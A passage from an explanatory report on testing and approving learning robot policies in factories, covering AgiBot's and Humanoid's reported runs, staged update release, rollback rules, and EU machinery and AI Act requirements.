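Accounts of the June run also differ on its length. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), based on an interview with AgiBot executives, describes eight robots working around the clock. Zhang (2026), in *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*, reports that they worked from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. Six such days make 66 hours, which fits the claim of more than 64. AgiBot gives about 100 cumulative hours in another statement. It may have counted the hours differently, but nobody can calculate a rate per hour until the company explains the difference.

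Zhang's report comes closest to an outside account. Early in the run, one robot lost its connection to the test equipment, two tablets ended up stacked, and someone had to step in. The robot reported the fault, moved to another station and was working again about two minutes later. The success rate briefly fell to around 99.96%. Zhang also reports that engineers had fixed about 60 problems since the robots began work on a secondary line in December 2025, including lost commands and collisions caused by misread sensors.

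Those fixes changed the system between December and June, so results from before a fix are only partial evidence of the repaired system's reliability, even if no network weight changed. The fixes also show how much of the early unreliability came from problems with sensors and communication, which further training of the policy might not have solved.

AgiBot has not published which movements it trained by reinforcement learning on the tablet line, or whether any policy kept learning during the April and June runs. Some of the evidence suggests that engineers did most of the adapting. Li Long, who heads Longcheer's robotics business, told Zhang that every new application still needs training by algorithm engineers. CnTechPost reports that retraining takes up to four hours when the line changes products. Infobae mentions a five-minute calibration for different tablet models, which may be a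 separate step. The November claim of skills learned in tens of minutes may be true of a single skill, but setting up a workstation takes longer. AgiBot's executives put it at about four months for the first station and one to two weeks for later ones.

The physical changes the company has described were mild. A tablet lying a centimetre off its expected position changes the geometry, and a different model can change the size and weight, but neither AgiBot nor the press has reported results for worn grippers, weakened motors or slippery parts. The runs are therefore decent evidence that robots can load test stations for days, but they provide very little evidence about learning after a physical change.

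No independent audit of these runs appears to have been published. OKDIARIO noted after the June run that outside data on costs and errors were still missing. Even so, AgiBot and Lens Technology plan to put dozens of G2 robots on smartphone test lines, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026). It would be useful for the companies to publish failure counts from those lines for each software version.

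### Humanoid's bottles, cans and bags

The London company Humanoid has described its training in much more detail. Its *KinetIQ Ascend*, published in mid-2026, starts with a vision-language-action model trained on human demonstrations, then trains it further by reinforcement learning on real two-armed robots.

| Task | Robot time | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing a bottle to a person | about 3 days | 80% success | 98% success |
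| Lifting a tote with both arms | about 4 days | 77.6% success | 98.9% success |
| Picking steel rings from a bin | about 5 days | 60% of grasps succeed | 67% of grasps succeed |

During the handover training, the robot practised only with water bottles. The engineers then tested it on snack cans and small soft bags, and successful handovers per hour rose by 40% for cans and 13% for bags. They conclude that practising on one object improves picking in general. If that holds, a plant would not have to retrain the robot for every new part.

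The result is limited because the demonstrations used to train the starting policy already included cans and bags, so these objects were new only to the reinforcement learning stage. Cans also resemble bottles in shape. Humanoid attributes the smaller gain on bags partly to a strong starting policy and partly to bags needing a grasping strategy that the robot could not practise on bottles. Throughput can also rise just because the arm moves faster, so these gains do not show that the robot dropped fewer cans.

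Humanoid's text gives no trial counts either. If the 98% came from one failure in 50 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 9%. The company's target is 99.9%, which would require another twentyfold drop in failures. It expects to reach this with more robot time, because the real training curve has so far followed a simulated one that reached 100%. That forecast is reasonable for the range already covered, but simulated and real results can diverge once parts touch, and the rare failures left at 98% may differ from those training has already removed. The Robot Report's *Humanoid says KinetIQ Ascend reinforcement learning approaches human-level dexterity* (2026) covered the announcement but was not an independent test.

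Humanoid's account of what went wrong is more useful to a plant than its success rates. In one run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to about 0.75 because conditions had become easier, not because of training. The engineers could tell because they had let a frozen copy of the starting policy control about 10% of the episodes, and its reward had risen just as much. Without that copy, they would have credited the update with an improvement caused by a change in ξ.

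This comparison works well while failures are common. A robot working around the clock at 20 seconds per job gives the frozen policy 432 jobs a day. A policy that fails 20% of the time fails about 86 of them, enough for a quick comparison. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it fails once every two or three days, and the comparison takes months.

Long training also damaged behaviour that the reward did not cover. The model plans two seconds of movement at a time, and each new plan must start by copying the part of the old plan that the robot is still carrying out. The reward depended only on the movements the robot executed, so nothing kept the copies accurate. Small errors passed from plan to plan, and the idle arm slowly drifted until the movements oscillated and training broke down. The engineers fixed this by penalising inaccurate copies. A test that counted only successful picks could have missed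 the early drift, so it is worth repeating old tests after an update even when the robot's performance on the task is improving.

The robot kept some other skills. After practising only the picking stage with the rings, it could still transfer them to the conveyor at the higher speed. It also still followed instructions about which arm to use, although it had not practised this during reinforcement learning. Updates therefore do not always destroy old skills, but a plant can only find out which ones remain by testing.

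### Releasing an update in stages

An untested update should not start at full speed on good parts. Staged release gives the new version control gradually, with checks at each stage for failures that would do more damage if discovered later.

1. The new policy runs in simulation over a grid of physical settings, including every condition that caused a past failure.
2. It then runs beside the old policy on the real line. It receives the same observations and computes commands, but only the old policy's commands reach the machine.
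3. The new policy takes control at one station, with limits on speed and force.
4. Engineers raise the limits and add stations as successful jobs accumulate. They keep the old version installed so that they can switch back at once.

Engineers can use simulation to reject a bad update with little effort, but they can rely on it much less to approve a good one, as FORGE's failures on a real arm showed. Past failures are particularly useful to test in simulation because engineers already know they happen.

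Running a new policy alongside the old one, without executing its commands, reveals extreme commands without risk. It cannot show what the new policy's commands would have done, because the next observation depends on the old policy's actions. For example, if the new policy would have pushed a plug slightly further left, the test does not show whether the plug would have jammed.

An updated policy can keep some of the evidence gathered for the old one. Suppose the old policy fails in fewer than 0.1% of jobs, and the new one would act differently in fewer than 0.1% of them. The new one then fails in fewer than 0.2%, provided conditions stay the same. A plant could check the second condition on about 3,000 recorded jobs without using any production time. This method suits small repairs that affect one kind of situation, such as a correction that switches on only when the insertion force is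 unusually high. A whole network retrained overnight will probably issue slightly different commands in every job, and engineers would have to justify which differences are too small to matter. Even identical weights can produce slightly different commands on different computers, as Humanoid found when it compared its robots with its training servers.

Limits on speed and force reduce the damage a bad command can do. Halving the speed of an arm cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. Humanoid's robots measure the force at the wrist, stop when it crosses a threshold, and replay their latest commands in reverse to pull the arm back. But success at low speed does not guarantee success at full speed. When Humanoid ran a policy faster without retraining it, the arm began to withdraw before the gripper had closed. So the plant has to repeat at least part of the test after each increase in speed.

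Staff need to agree beforehand on a rule for switching back to the old version. Suppose they switch back if the new policy fails twice within its first 500 jobs, which take just under three hours. A policy that fails 1% of the time triggers the rule in 96% of cases. One that fails 0.1% of the time triggers it in 9%, which is acceptable if switching is quick. But if an update raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the rule is triggered in only 26% of cases, so it usually misses slightly worse updates even though it catches badly broken ones.

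Rolling back to the old version is also safe only while that version still suits the machine. If the plant updated the policy because the sockets became tighter, rolling back restores the policy that could not insert parts into them. For such updates, the fallback has to be a scripted recovery, a human operator or a line stop.

### What European law and the robot standard require

As of December 2026, the main European rules for learning machinery do not yet apply. The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It refers to "self-evolving behaviour" but does not define the term. The term clearly covers a policy that keeps training in the plant, but it is debatable whether it also covers a network that finished training before delivery.

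The strictest duty is that an outside body must assess, before sale, any machine-learning component that performs a safety function and has fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. Stopping an arm when a person comes near is one such function. A policy that inserts plugs while a conventional circuit limits the force and stops the arm does not normally perform a safety function, so a manufacturer has a strong legal reason to keep the learning policy separate from the safety functions.

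A machine with a self-evolving control system that operates with varying degrees of autonomy must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves. Where software performs safety functions, the machine must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

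The Regulation also affects who is responsible for an update. Anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for what it affects. A physical or digital change is a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires significant new protective measures. A plant that retrains a robot on its own initiative could therefore take on these duties if the new behaviour defeats the existing safeguards. Updates that the manufacturer planned from the start are not substantial modifications.

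The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which in machinery are mainly AI safety components in products that need an outside assessment. Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness. Developers of systems that continue to learn must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. On a production line, this could happen if a success detector accepted half-inserted plugs and the policy then trained on them as successes.

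The National Law Review reported that the EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. During the negotiations, lawmakers considered regulating AI in machinery through machinery law instead of directly through the AI Act, so manufacturers should check the amended text to see which duties apply to them and under which law.

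ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Its first part covers the robot itself, and its second covers the complete application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surrounding cell. The new edition makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit and adds guidance on robots that share space with people, which had been in a separate document. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

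These rules mainly protect people. None sets a minimum rate of successful insertions, so a robot could ruin one part in ten and still comply with all of them, provided it did so safely. The contract between the plant and its supplier has to set the 0.1% limit, the number of trials and the conditions those trials must cover.

### Freezing the policy or approving the way it changes

Cautious engineers would freeze the policy between approvals. The robot collects data during production, engineers train a new version elsewhere, and the plant installs it only after it passes the full test. Every job the frozen version completes adds to its record, and if something fails, the engineers know which network was running. A month of production can then support a stronger claim of reliability than it could if the policy were updated nightly, because each nightly version would run for only a day.

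A policy with frozen weights can still adapt if it has memory. For example, it can infer that a part is heavy and change its movements. The test only has to include enough heavy parts, and run for long enough, for the policy to adapt in this way. If the memory lasts across many jobs, as it does in the system of Shi and colleagues, the test also has to cover what the policy does after a series of failures.

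A frozen policy cannot adapt when conditions change between approvals. Suppose tighter sockets raise the failure rate from 0.1% to 5%, and a new version needs a night of training and 17 hours of testing. At 20 seconds per job, a robot that kept working through the 17 hours of testing would fail about 150 times. The plant can avoid these failures by stopping the station or handing it to a person, but it then loses the robot's output. Most plants could accept the delay for a change that happens once a quarter, but if batches change every day, approval would always come too late.

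Supporters of continuous learning reply that the plant should approve the update procedure. The approval would specify which data the procedure may use, which weights it may change, which tests each version must pass, and when to restore the old version. Versions that meet these conditions could go into service without new approval. US medical device law already allows something similar. A manufacturer can describe future changes and how it will test them in a predetermined change control plan. Changes that follow the authorised plan do not need a new submission. Similarly, under Article 43 of the AI Act, changes to a learning system do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

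Approving a procedure still requires trials, which must show that the procedure rarely releases a harmful version. Each trial would be a complete update rather than a single insertion. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of updates are harmful, testers would need 59 updates in a row without a harmful one, each starting from a realistic physical change. If each update took three days of training, as in the shortest of Humanoid's runs, training alone would take 177 days of robot time, and testing each version would add more. Several test rigs could share the work, and simulation could find the worst faults first.

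The procedure is much easier to approve when something outside the learned network limits what an update can do. If a correction may change each command by at most 20%, engineers can test the machine at both ends of that range before any learning starts. For the slide with a gain of 1, they would test gains of 0.8 and 1.2. On the nominal machine, the slide is stable at both gains and at every fixed gain between them. By the same calculation, at a gain of 1.2 the slide becomes unstable once its response b exceeds about 1.67, compared with 2 at the original gain. The approval would therefore have to set a tighter upper limit on b or forbid corrections that increase the gain.

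There is no comparable limit on what can happen when further training changes all the weights of a large network. Until someone publishes failure counts across many such updates on a working line, the evidence better supports freezing the network between approvals when parts are expensive to spoil. The plant can still reasonably make small, bounded corrections between approvals, as long as it records every version and runs a frozen copy on some of the jobs.
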